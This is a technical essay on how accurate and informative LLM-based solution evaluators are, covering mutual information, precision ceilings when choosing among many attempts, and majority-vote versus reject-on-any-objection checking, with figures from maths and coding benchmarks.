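On GSM8K, the evaluator's verdict is only 0.6 percentage points more accurate than calling everything correct, yet it removes a quarter of the uncertainty. These figures are consistent because accuracy and information are different measures. Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, show that a classifier that always names the more common class carries no information, however accurate it is. A classifier that is always wrong carries complete information, since a user can reverse its answers. Hu, He and Yuan (2011), in *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications*, warn that mutual information can rank classifiers in unreasonable ways, because it doesn't always rise with the number of right answers.

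This creates a problem for the argument about DIANOIA, because Yang and colleagues conclude from Fano's inequality, in an appendix, that a signal with more information about correctness always allows fewer errors. Their derivation requires h(Pₑ) ≤ H(Q|S) for the more informative signal, but Fano's inequality is h(Pₑ) ≥ H(Q|S). It gives a minimum error rate for each signal, and the signal with the lower minimum can still have the higher error rate.

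We can see this at a base rate of 40% by comparing the evaluator in their example with a slightly different one that accepts every correct solution and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | T | F | Information | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evaluator | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.446 bits | 12% |
| More lenient evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.453 bits | 18% |

The lenient evaluator's verdicts carry slightly more information, even though it makes 50% more errors, because its rejections are always right and therefore very informative. The conclusion in the appendix still holds for perfect tests, which leave no uncertainty, but it fails as a general rule for comparing fallible evaluators.

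Which evaluator is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If discarding a correct solution is more than twice as bad as accepting a wrong one, the lenient evaluator is better. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) describes a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which says that one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, however the errors are weighed, if and only if the second can be produced by adding random noise to the first. The better signal then also carries at least as much information, but a signal that carries more information isn't always better. Rauh and colleagues construct a case in which the more informative signal yields an average payoff of 3/8 and the less informative one yields 1/2. Much of the extra information in their example is about a situation where the decision makes no difference.

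The same is true of the evaluators that Kong and colleagues tested on real proofs in VerifierBench. The table is calculated from their published values of T and F, assuming a base rate of 50%.

| Evaluator | Right verdicts | Accepted proofs that are correct | Rejected proofs that are wrong | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 75% | 78% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 65% | 89% | 18% |
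| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% | 61% | 91% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 66% | 66% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 are right about equally often, but Claude's verdicts carry twice as much information because its rare rejections are very reliable. GPT-5.2 nevertheless had a much higher balanced F1. Claude is far better for discarding bad proofs without losing good ones, though GPT-5.2's acceptances are slightly more trustworthy.

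Blackwell's condition holds for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. Randomly reversing about 20% of GPT-5.5's acceptances and 19% of its rejections would produce GPT-5.2's error rates. On proofs like these, a user who can get one verdict from either model therefore has no reason to prefer GPT-5.2's, however serious each kind of error is.

### What the proof of the ranking covers

Yang and colleagues state their ranking of self-critique, pseudo-verification and execution as a formal proposition, but they prove only part of it. They assume that self-critique sometimes accepts wrong solutions and sometimes rejects correct ones. Either verdict then leaves some doubt about whether the solution is correct, so self-critique carries less information than a perfect test. The same reasoning applies to pseudo-verification, but the proof does not compare it with self-critique.

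Self-critique and the evaluator's report come from separate calls to a model with different instructions, and either could catch an error that the other misses. We therefore can't assume that self-critique is a noisy version of the evaluator's report, so we can't use Blackwell's condition to derive the lower half of the ranking.

The 46% given for self-critique in the ranking comes from error rates that Yang and colleagues chose as an illustration. With the T and F implied by the first reading of the GSM8K figures, their actual evaluator would remove only about 26% of the uncertainty at the same 40% base rate. This doesn't show that self-critique is better, since nobody measured the 46%. A fair comparison would have the same model judge the same solutions under both sets of instructions.

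### A limit on computation

Treating the verdict's information as a limit on the whole system raises a deeper difficulty. The problem and the solution together already determine whether the solution is correct, apart from disagreements about how much a proof must spell out. An evaluator therefore cannot reduce uncertainty, in the sense defined above, for a reader who has both texts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a general proof that a signal computed entirely from the input adds no information for a reader who already has the input.

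By this measure, running a program's tests adds nothing either, because the program and the tests already determine the result. *Odds Law* (2026) allows for this by basing the limit on a system's reliability on the information in all the evidence the system can observe, however many checkers it combines. One verdict may contain only a small part of that information. For a mathematical solution, the evidence includes the full text, so the theoretical limit is perfect reliability.

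No real reader comes close to that limit, because extracting the answer from the text takes work. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure that accounts for this work. Their main example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. The messages carry full information about the enemy's plans, because an analyst with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to an analyst who can't break the code.

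Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a set V of prediction rules that a particular reader is able to apply. Each rule takes some evidence X and gives a probability for each possible value of Q. Its penalty in each case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. H_V(Q|X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve with the evidence, and H_V(Q) is the lowest it can achieve without it. The usable information is the difference:

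I_V(X → Q) = H_V(Q) − H_V(Q|X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, it can be much lower. It is never negative on average, because by definition a reader can always ignore the evidence.

Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality, so no computation on evidence can increase the information that evidence carries about something else. Computation can increase usable information, though, as when decrypting a message helps a reader who couldn't decrypt it alone. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable without adding any.

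When an evaluator reads a twenty-page proof and reports that a lemma on page 12 is false, that fact was already in the proof, but a reader with ten minutes might not have found it. The value of the report is therefore the usable information it adds to what the reader could have worked out from the proof. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional measure of usable information for this kind of comparison.

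On this view, an evaluator's value depends on the reader as well as on its own accuracy. A strong model's report may give a weak model a lot of information but add little for a reader who can check the proof just as well. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions.

The evaluator has computational limits too. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many fields, the accuracy of a language-model evaluator's verdicts fell to near chance. The evaluator probably lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. A proof at the limit of a model's ability could have the same effect, even though every fact needed to judge it follows from the text.

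Researchers could measure the usable information in a diagnostic report directly by giving the same reader a set of solutions, once with the reports and once without, and comparing the penalties on the probabilities it states. They would need to know which solutions are correct. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates become reliable with enough examples, provided that V isn't too complex. Yang and colleagues did not run this comparison.

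### Rereading the solution and checking the listed errors

DIANOIA's reviewer and synthesizer read the solutions as well as the evaluator's reports. Either can disagree with the evaluator, so the information in its verdict doesn't limit what they can achieve.

Yang and colleagues corrupted up to 25% of the evaluator's evidence, and accuracy barely changed. If this means they reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random, the share of uncertainty the verdicts removed would have fallen from about 25% to about 5%. A system that depended heavily on the verdicts should have lost more accuracy, although the test was small.

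However, being free to disagree with the verdict doesn't make a reader more accurate. On GSM8K, the reviewers were wrong slightly more often than the evaluator, so rereading the solutions gave them no visible advantage over accepting its verdict.

The list of errors can be more useful than the verdict, for example when repairing a solution. Correctness is a single yes-or-no fact, so no report can carry more than 1 bit about it. But if a 20-step solution has one wrong step, and each step is equally likely to be the wrong one, the location of the error carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. I(Q;S) doesn't count information about location, because it measures only what a signal reveals about whether the solution is correct.

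The second is that a specific error is often easy to check. Suppose a solution claims that 8,051 is prime. A reader with time for only a few divisions probably won't discover that this is false. If the evaluator writes that 8,051 = 83 × 97, the reader can confirm the error with one multiplication, without having to trust the evaluator.

This works only for rejections, because an acceptance comes with no listed errors for the reader to check. If a reader corrected every false rejection on GSM8K by dismissing the invented errors, and kept every justified rejection, T would rise to 1 and F would stay at 0.28. The share of uncertainty removed would rise from 25% to 59%, and all the remaining wrong verdicts would be false acceptances.

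In practice the gain would be smaller, because evaluators sometimes reject a wrong proof for a bad reason, as GPT-5.5 did on VerifierBench. A reader who dismissed its rejections whenever the reason was bad would accept all the correct proofs, but also 44.9% of the wrong ones, up from 26.7%. At a base rate of 50%, checking the reasons would still raise the share of uncertainty removed from 21% to 35%. Whether that is an improvement depends again on how harmful it is to accept a wrong proof compared with rejecting a correct one.

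## The limit on choosing the best of many attempts

A single verdict leaves much of the uncertainty about a solution, so users often have the solver attempt a problem many times and let the evaluator choose which attempt to submit. This fails if no attempt is correct, or if the evaluator chooses a wrong attempt over a correct one. More attempts make the first failure rarer but do little to prevent the second.

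Coverage is the probability that at least one attempt is correct. If the solver gets a problem right with probability p, coverage after N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches 100% as N grows for any p above zero. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed that coverage kept growing with the number of attempts, while common ways of picking the right answer did not always keep improving. In an example Iyengar gives, Llama 3 8B attempted each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark thousands of times. Coverage reached 98%, but the most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

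### The success formula

Iyengar's formula covers a simple selection rule. The solver writes N solutions to one problem, the evaluator judges each of them, and the system submits one of the accepted solutions at random. If the evaluator accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. The derivation uses the true acceptance rate T, the false acceptance rate F and the base rate p:

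1. The chance that a solution is correct and the evaluator accepts it is a = Tp.
2. The chance that the evaluator accepts a solution, correct or not, is s = Tp + F(1 − p).
3. The evaluator rejects all N solutions with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ.
4. An accepted solution is correct with probability a/s, however many others the evaluator accepted.

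Multiplying the last two results gives

success rate = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the success rate rises towards a/s but never exceeds it. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling because a/s is the evaluator's precision.

The table compares coverage with the success rates of two evaluators when 40% of solutions are correct. Evaluator A is from the earlier examples (T = 0.9, F = 0.2). Evaluator B has rates that Iyengar measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems (T = 0.931, F = 0.507). These rates are for a language-model evaluator picked at random from eight to judge solutions by Llama 3.1 70B.

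| Attempts | Coverage | Success with evaluator A | Success with evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 37% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% | 49% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% | 53% |
| 5 | 92% | 72% | 55% |
| 10 | 99% | 75% | 55% |
| No limit | 100% | 75% | 55% |

With evaluator B, nearly all the improvement comes in the first three attempts. After ten, the solver has almost certainly written a correct solution, but the system still submits a wrong one 45% of the time.

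With only one attempt, using either evaluator gives worse results than submitting the solution unchecked, because the evaluator rejects some correct solutions and the system has nothing to replace them with. Iyengar found that filtering a software-repair agent's single attempt through a language-model evaluator lowered the share of issues it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. A system that has to answer can avoid this loss by submitting a rejected solution when it has no accepted one.

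Choosing at random among the accepted solutions gives the same success rate as stopping at the first accepted one. Iyengar found that, on programming-contest problems with example tests as the evaluator, stopping early used 5–25% less computation and had about the same success rate.

Lu and colleagues tested this stopping rule on all 144 pairings of 12 small open models, one as solver and one as evaluator. The gains they predicted from precision correlated much more strongly with the measured gains when they allowed up to ten attempts than up to three, as expected, because the success rate approaches its limit gradually. The correlation means that the predictions ranked the pairings roughly correctly, but the predicted gains could still be too large or too small.

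False acceptances reduce the success rate less when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that the reduction is at most N × F, compared with an evaluator that has the same T but never accepts a wrong solution. With F = 0.01 and five attempts, the reduction is at most 5 percentage points.

When a solver makes many attempts at a hard problem, the evaluator's errors can remove almost all the benefit of choosing among them. Suppose a solver is right 1% of the time and makes 1,000 attempts. On average, 10 are correct and 990 are wrong. Evaluator A accepts 9 of the correct solutions and 198 of the wrong ones, so a randomly chosen accepted solution has about a 4% chance of being correct.

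### Why selection on GSM8K fell short of the formula

The formula overestimates how often selection succeeds in DIANOIA. The GSM8K figures used earlier (a base rate of 83.6%, a precision of 94.0% and a T of 86.6%) give an s of about 0.77. With three attempts, the predicted success rate is therefore 0.94 × (1 − 0.23³), or about 93%, but Yang and colleagues measured 87.0%.

Uneven difficulty could explain the gap by itself. The formula holds for one problem, or for a set of problems that all have the same p, T and F. But a solver gets some GSM8K problems right nearly every time and others almost never. Suppose it solves 80% of the problems on every attempt and each of the rest on 18% of attempts, which averages 83.6%. In the table, T and F are the same for both groups, so the precision over all solutions is still 94%.

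| Problems | Share of the set | Base rate | Coverage after three attempts | Success after three attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 20% | 18% | 45% | 31% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 83.6% | 89% | 86% | 88% |

Choosing from three attempts now succeeds 86% of the time, close to the measured figure, and even a perfect evaluator would reach only 89%. The overall precision of 94% is misleading because most of the accepted solutions are to easy problems, whereas selection submits one answer per problem. The ceiling for a set of problems is the average of the individual problems' ceilings.

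The split in this example is invented, but such unevenness is common. Llama 3 8B solves the MATH problems in Iyengar's data 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

The evaluator's error rates can also vary with problem difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models accepted a larger share of correct solutions on easier problems, but the share of wrong solutions they accepted did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty.

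A low T on hard problems would barely show in the overall figures. In the GSM8K example, only about 4% of the correct solutions are to hard problems. If T on those problems were 0.5 instead of 0.866, the overall T would fall by less than two points, but success after three attempts would fall from 86% to 84%.

Yang and colleagues may also have used a different selection rule from the formula's. They say the evaluator ranked the candidates, which suggests that they chose the one it rated highest instead of a random accepted one. This rule would do worse than the formula predicts if the evaluator were most confident about some of the wrong solutions. Their system presumably also submitted an answer when the evaluator had rejected all three, but this would raise the predicted success rate by less than a percentage point. Telling these explanations apart would require the evaluator's verdicts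 on each problem.

### The evidence from code

The argument that false acceptances limit repeated attempts comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task's original tests served as the evaluator, and the much larger test suites in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ stood in for ground truth. A program that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite counted as a false acceptance.

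Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Such a model can't match that accuracy no matter how many programs it writes, if the same tests are used to choose among them.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm of submitting a wrong program. They scored a correct submission as 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one, and gave 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they show, even though they ignored the cost of computation.

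Extra attempts become harmful because of uneven difficulty. The model solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues give approximate rates for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval:

- The model solves 58% of the tasks easily, with a success rate of 87% per attempt. It solves the other 42% only 13% of the time.
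- The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.
- By the precision formula, an accepted program is therefore correct 96% of the time on an easy task, but only 37% of the time on a hard one.

With these rates, the best number of attempts is two if the penalty is 1, and one if the penalty is 2. If the penalty is high enough, it is best not to attempt the tasks at all.

These experiments used software tests, but the formula also applies to a language model that judges proofs. Wrong submissions do harm in mathematics too, because a mathematician can waste a week on a false proof.

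### Stronger solvers and false acceptance

Iyengar repeated the HumanEval comparison in 2026 with 17 models and found that F rises with the solver's strength. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The correlation between F and single-attempt accuracy was 0.97 (1 means identical rankings). On MBPP, it was 0.95 across 10 models.

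A strong solver's wrong programs are more likely to pass, but it writes far fewer of them, so a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. This is why Stroebl and colleagues report more "false positives" from weaker models. They measure the share of passing programs that are wrong (1 minus precision), while Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass (F).

For example, suppose the tests accept every correct program. A weak solver with a base rate of 10% and an F of 1.5% then has a precision of 88%. A strong solver with a base rate of 85% and an F of 31% has a precision of 95%, although its F is about 20 times higher.

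The same pattern appears when language models judge solutions. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger solvers' errors were considerably harder to detect, while their correct solutions were only slightly easier to recognize. Filtering can therefore narrow the accuracy gap between weaker and stronger solvers. When GPT-4o filtered 64 solutions per problem from the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, the gap between them shrank by 75.7%.

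This fits with Stroebl and colleagues' results. A weaker solver can nearly match a somewhat stronger one if the evaluator catches more of the weaker solver's errors, unless the weaker solver's accuracy ceiling is below the stronger solver's accuracy on a single attempt.

When an evaluator returns a score, some of the effect comes from where the user sets the acceptance threshold. Iyengar compared MATH-500 solutions by Llama 3.1 70B and its 8-billion-parameter version, using scores from 19 reward models (models trained to score solutions). With the same threshold for both solvers, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong solutions than of the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each solver so that 90% of its correct solutions passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the larger model's wrong solutions, about what chance would produce.

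The larger model's solutions tended to score higher, whether right or wrong. A user who switches to a stronger solver should therefore reset the threshold, which requires some of the new solver's solutions already known to be right or wrong. A fixed set of tests, or an evaluator that returns only yes or no, has no threshold to reset.

### Submitting the top-scored attempt

Many systems submit the solution with the highest score instead of choosing among accepted solutions at random. Iyengar shows that the limit for these systems is the precision at the very top of the score range, because with enough attempts some solution will almost always get the highest possible score.

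Suppose an evaluator scores 100 solutions from 0 to 10, and 40 of them are correct:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 8–9 | 26 | 6 | 81% |
| 0–7 | 11 | 51 | 18% |

Perfect scores are less reliable here than scores of 8 or 9, perhaps because a few wrong solutions look flawless. If the system treats each row as a single score and breaks ties at random, its success rate rises from 40% with one attempt to 68% with seven. It then falls to 51% with 50 attempts, because by then the system nearly always submits a solution that scored 10. If the system instead chooses at random among all solutions that score 8 or more, its success rate can't exceed 76%.

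The highest scores can also be the most reliable, in which case choosing the top-scoring solution works better. In Iyengar's data, choosing by a score that combines many evaluators' judgments was right on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for selection by verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing by the same score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for selection with a single verdict per solution. Finding out which method suits a task requires some labelled solutions.

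### How the evaluator's ROC curve sets the gain

A scored evaluator's ROC curve plots T against F for every possible threshold. It runs from the lower left, where the evaluator accepts almost nothing, to the upper right, where it accepts everything.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that, for a given problem, the base rate and this curve completely determine how accuracy changes with more attempts. If the solver keeps trying until a solution passes the threshold, the average number of attempts is

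1 / (Tp + F(1 − p))

and the accuracy is the precision at that threshold. A stricter threshold therefore means more attempts, and usually higher precision.

If the curve starts at T = 0 with slope m, accuracy approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

as the threshold becomes stricter. The slope is the ratio of T to F among the highest-scoring solutions. With a base rate of 40%, a slope of 4.5 gives a limit of 75%, and a slope of 20 gives 93%. If some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

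Top-score selection approaches the same limit but usually takes more attempts to reach a given accuracy, because it always draws all N solutions, while a threshold lets the system stop as soon as one scores high enough. Dorner and colleagues prove this for concave curves, which never get steeper from left to right. They also prove that more attempts can't make top-score selection less accurate on such curves. In the example with scores from 0 to 10, the slope rises from 1.5 to 6.5, so the curve isn't concave, and accuracy eventually falls as attempts increase.

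The early gains depend on the other end of the curve. With two or three attempts, the evaluator mainly needs to recognize clearly bad solutions. With hundreds, several solutions will have very high scores, and the evaluator has to tell the correct ones from the most convincing wrong ones. An evaluator can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

Accuracy with few attempts is a poor guide to accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues prove that two evaluators can have the same accuracy up to some number of attempts, after which one approaches 100% while the other stops improving, even if both accuracy curves are concave.

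They found a milder case of this on GSM8K. The solver was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion. Selection was equally accurate with either evaluator when there were few attempts, but a clear gap appeared as the number grew.

The theory predicted accuracy on individual questions very closely. Dorner and colleagues used the same 1,000 solutions per question to estimate the curve and to simulate selection, so this result confirms the mathematics but doesn't test how well the theory forecasts accuracy on new solutions.

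Users can forecast results if they measure the evaluator's errors directly. Iyengar estimated the success formula's inputs from 32 labelled solutions per problem and predicted results for up to 8,192 attempts. With a simulated evaluator, these predictions were off by an average of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for a curve extrapolated from the early growth. With real software tests, the formula's advantage was only about 0.6 points. The extrapolated curve did better when the highest-scoring solution was selected, partly because a small labelled sample contains few of the top-scoring solutions that determine the result.

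### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling is a precision, so it depends only on the base rate and the ratio of T to F, not on the number of attempts. More attempts help a system approach its ceiling, but they can raise it only by making a stricter threshold practical, and only if the evaluator's highest scores are its most reliable.

For evaluator B, halving F would raise the ceiling from 55% to 71%, while raising T to 1 would raise it only to 57%. Lowering F can therefore be worthwhile even if T also falls. At a base rate of 40%, and with the rates Kong and colleagues measured on proofs, the stricter GPT-5.5 would have a ceiling of about 66%, compared with 51% for the more lenient Claude Opus 4.8. Because its T is lower, GPT-5.5 would need more attempts to find a proof it accepts.

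A better solver raises p. With evaluator B, raising p from 40% to 60% raises the ceiling from 55% to 73% if T and F stay the same. F would probably rise, because a stronger solver's errors are harder to detect. But even if the evaluator accepted every wrong solution, the ceiling would be 58%, still above 55%.

Solvers tend to fail on the same problems, which usually limits the gain from adding a second one. In Iyengar's data, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B each solved the same 38 of the 128 MATH problems less than 5% of the time. Dividing the attempts between them gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points it would have gained if their failures had been independent.

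Repair can exceed the limit on selection because it can produce a correct solution that was not among the original attempts. On GSM8K, DIANOIA's full system, which rewrites solutions, scored about 4 points higher than selection from three attempts. But the same evaluator determines when rewriting stops, so false acceptances still limit the result. If rewriting fixes some wrong solutions but makes others more convincing, F will rise along with p.

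## Repeated checks and panels of evaluators

Checking each attempt more than once might raise an evaluator's precision ceiling, which generating more attempts cannot do. A user can run one evaluator several times on the same attempt, or ask several different evaluators, and combine the verdicts. This works very well if the verdicts' errors are independent. The table shows results for the evaluator from the earlier examples (T = 0.9, F = 0.2) at a base rate of 40%, with attempts accepted by majority vote.

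| Independent calls | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 10% | 86% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 2% | 97% |

Independence means that if one call accepts a wrong solution, the next call is no more likely to accept it than any other wrong solution. Calls to real evaluators are not independent, because when a proof's error is well hidden, an evaluator that missed it once tends to miss it again, and other evaluators often miss it too.

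### The reviewer bound in DIANOIA

Yang and colleagues derive a best-case formula for a panel of reviewers. In their model, K solvers each propose a solution, and at least one of the solutions is correct. K − 1 reviewers read each proposal, and each reviewer misjudges it with probability e < 0.5. The synthesizer considers only proposals that pass execution tests and that at least one reviewer endorses.

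The tests remove every wrong proposal, so the system can fail only if all the reviewers reject the correct one. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability e^(K−1). The chance of choosing a correct proposal is then at least

1 − e^(K−1)

With three solvers and an error rate of 20%, the bound is 96%.

The bound depends heavily on tests, which mathematics in prose doesn't have. A wrong proposal needs only one endorsement to be eligible, and two reviewers with a 20% error rate would give it at least one 36% of the time. If one of three proposals is correct and the synthesizer picks at random among those with an endorsement, it would choose the correct one only about 66% of the time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound weakens when an evaluator replaces the tests, but they don't calculate by how much.

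They also give a version for reviewers who share errors. If ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' errors, the chance of failure becomes

eρ + e^(K−1)(1 − ρ)

This would happen if the reviewers all made the same judgment with probability ρ and otherwise judged independently. Extra reviewers shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. With e = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, two reviewers fail 12% of the time, and adding more cannot bring this rate below 10%.

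Yang and colleagues did not measure ρ. They report a correlation of −0.15 between the solvers' successes on MBPP, but this describes which problems the solvers get right, not whether reviewers make the same mistakes. DIANOIA's reviewers are copies of one model reading the same report, so their errors could easily be correlated.

The main results don't test the bound either, because DIANOIA normally uses one reviewer per proposal. On MBPP, where the reviewers saw real test results, accuracy was 83.2% with no reviewer, 84.6% with one and 85.8% with three. With three reviewers instead of one, DIANOIA solved six more of the 500 tasks, which could be chance, and used 2.6 times as many tokens.

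### When a majority vote lowers precision

Iyengar models repeated checks by giving each solution its own acceptance probability, the share of calls that accept it. A majority vote over many calls will almost always accept a solution with a 75% acceptance probability and almost always reject one with 25%. Voting therefore corrects mistakes made by a minority of calls, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely when most calls are wrong about a solution.

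Let Tₖ and Fₖ be the shares of correct and wrong solutions that a majority of k calls accepts. For a given problem, k calls lower the precision ceiling compared with one call exactly when

Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

Voting does harm when it raises the false-acceptance rate, F, by a larger factor than the true-acceptance rate. Two of Iyengar's examples show that a rise in F alone isn't enough. In both, the base rate is 40%. Each call has a 75% chance of accepting a wrong solution if it is among the 60% that are hard to catch, and a 5% chance otherwise, so F is 47% with one call and approaches 60% with many.

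In the first example, the evaluator accepts the same 90% of correct solutions on every call and rejects the other 10%. Voting can't change T but raises F, so the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. In the second, the evaluator has a 60% chance of accepting each correct solution on each call. Voting raises T from 60% to nearly 100%, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53% even though F also rises.

To see which case real evaluators resemble, Iyengar used the panel of eight language models that evaluator B's error rates came from, and sent each call to one of the eight at random. The table compares the majority vote of nine calls with a single call.

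| | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances multiplied by | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| True acceptances multiplied by | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Effect on the ceiling | fell on 61% of problems | rose on 86% of problems |
| Average ceiling | about 72% either way | 57% before, 64% after |
| Change in success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points with 4 attempts, +4.8 with 64 |

Voting on nine calls did not help on MATH-500 because most of the panel accepted so many of the wrong answers. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight evaluators. A single call accepted 50.7% of wrong answers on average, so even nine independent calls with that error rate would not have reduced false acceptances. On GPQA, most wrong answers were presumably accepted by only a minority of the evaluators, and voting removed many of those errors.

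Extra checks also use computation that could go toward more attempts. Iyengar compared fixed policies with the best possible plan, assuming that a check uses as much computation as an attempt. On GPQA, always using nine checks fell 3.8 points short of the best plan, and always using one fell 2.6 points short. On MATH-500, the gaps were 1.7 points for nine checks and 0.1 for one.

The overall values of T and F are a poor guide to how much voting will help. On GPQA, a forecast based on averages over all problems was a gain of 10 points from nine checks with 64 attempts, about twice the real gain. Averaging hid how the evaluators' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the problem. When Iyengar kept the results for each problem separate, using 32 labelled solutions for each calibration problem, the forecast was 4.6 points.

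Other studies of mathematical evaluation, including Pandit and colleagues' test of GPT-OSS-20B, also found little benefit from voting. Ospanov and colleagues found that the most frequent of 16 grades agreed with the human grades on Trojan-Bench only slightly better than a single grade did. When the models had a reference solution and a marking scheme, voting raised kappa, a measure of agreement, by a relative 5% or so. The researchers had set the models to vary their output very little, so the 16 runs were nearly identical.

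### Rejecting on any objection

A stricter rule accepts a solution only if every call accepts it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, argue that this suits proofs because a single reading often misses a subtle error. If each of five independent readings has a 75% chance of missing the error, a majority vote will accept the proof 90% of the time, but the stricter rule will accept it only 24% of the time.

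But each extra call is another chance to reject a correct solution. Suppose the evaluator with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 judges 100 solutions, 40 of them correct. In the correlated case below, it always accepts 6 of the 60 wrong solutions and accepts each of the other 54 on one call in nine. It always rejects 2 of the 40 correct solutions and accepts each of the other 38 about 95% of the time. A single call gives the same result in the correlated and independent cases.

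| Calls, all of which must accept | Independent: correct accepted | Independent: wrong accepted | Independent: precision | Correlated: correct accepted | Correlated: wrong accepted | Correlated: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 12 | 75% | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| 3 | 29 | 0.5 | 98% | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| 5 | 24 | 0.02 | 99.9% | 29 | 6 | 83% |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 100% | 22 | 6 | 79% |

The user can reach almost any precision by rejecting more correct solutions if the evaluator's errors are independent. When the errors are correlated, three calls remove nearly all the wrong solutions that repeated checking can remove. Further calls lower precision because they reject more correct solutions while the six convincing wrong ones remain.

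A majority of nine calls would do better in the correlated case, accepting 38 correct solutions and 6 wrong ones for a precision of 86%. The any-objection rule works better when many wrong solutions get past most calls but not all of them. The example has no such solutions, but they may be common among real proofs. Naik and colleagues use an intermediate rule, requiring eight of twelve checks to accept.

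Huang and colleagues tested the rule in two main forms. In the simple form, the evaluator reads the whole proof several times. In the progressive form, it reads the whole proof once, then focuses on each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. It can still see the full proof while checking a part. With the settings in the table, this takes at most seven checks.

The results below are for olympiad proofs from IMO-GradingBench. The token counts give less weight to text the model reads than to text it writes, because reading costs less.

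| Method | GPT-5-mini: balanced F1 | GPT-5-mini: tokens per proof | Qwen3-30B-A3B: balanced F1 | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 78 | 3,000 | 52 | 3,100 |
| Twelve readings, any objection rejects | 87 | 35,700 | 77 | 40,700 |
| Progressive, any objection rejects | 85 | 7,100 | 79 | 11,700 |

The progressive form does about as well as twelve full readings while using a fifth to a third of the tokens. Some of this saving comes from stopping early. Directing each check to a different part of the proof may also help, by making the model less likely to repeat an oversight. A majority vote over the same number of readings barely improved on one reading.

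On all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, the progressive form lowered GPT-5-mini's T from 91.7% to 85.0% and its F from about 34% (implied by the published scores) to 18.4%. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 4.6 instead of 2.7. If one proof in ten is correct, precision rises from 23% to 34%, but the evaluator rejects 15% of the correct proofs instead of 8%.

Huang and colleagues believe the real loss is smaller. They reread proofs that the human graders had marked correct but the progressive evaluator had rejected, and judged whether each objection identified a critical error, identified a minor one or was unfounded.

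| Evaluator | Critical error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
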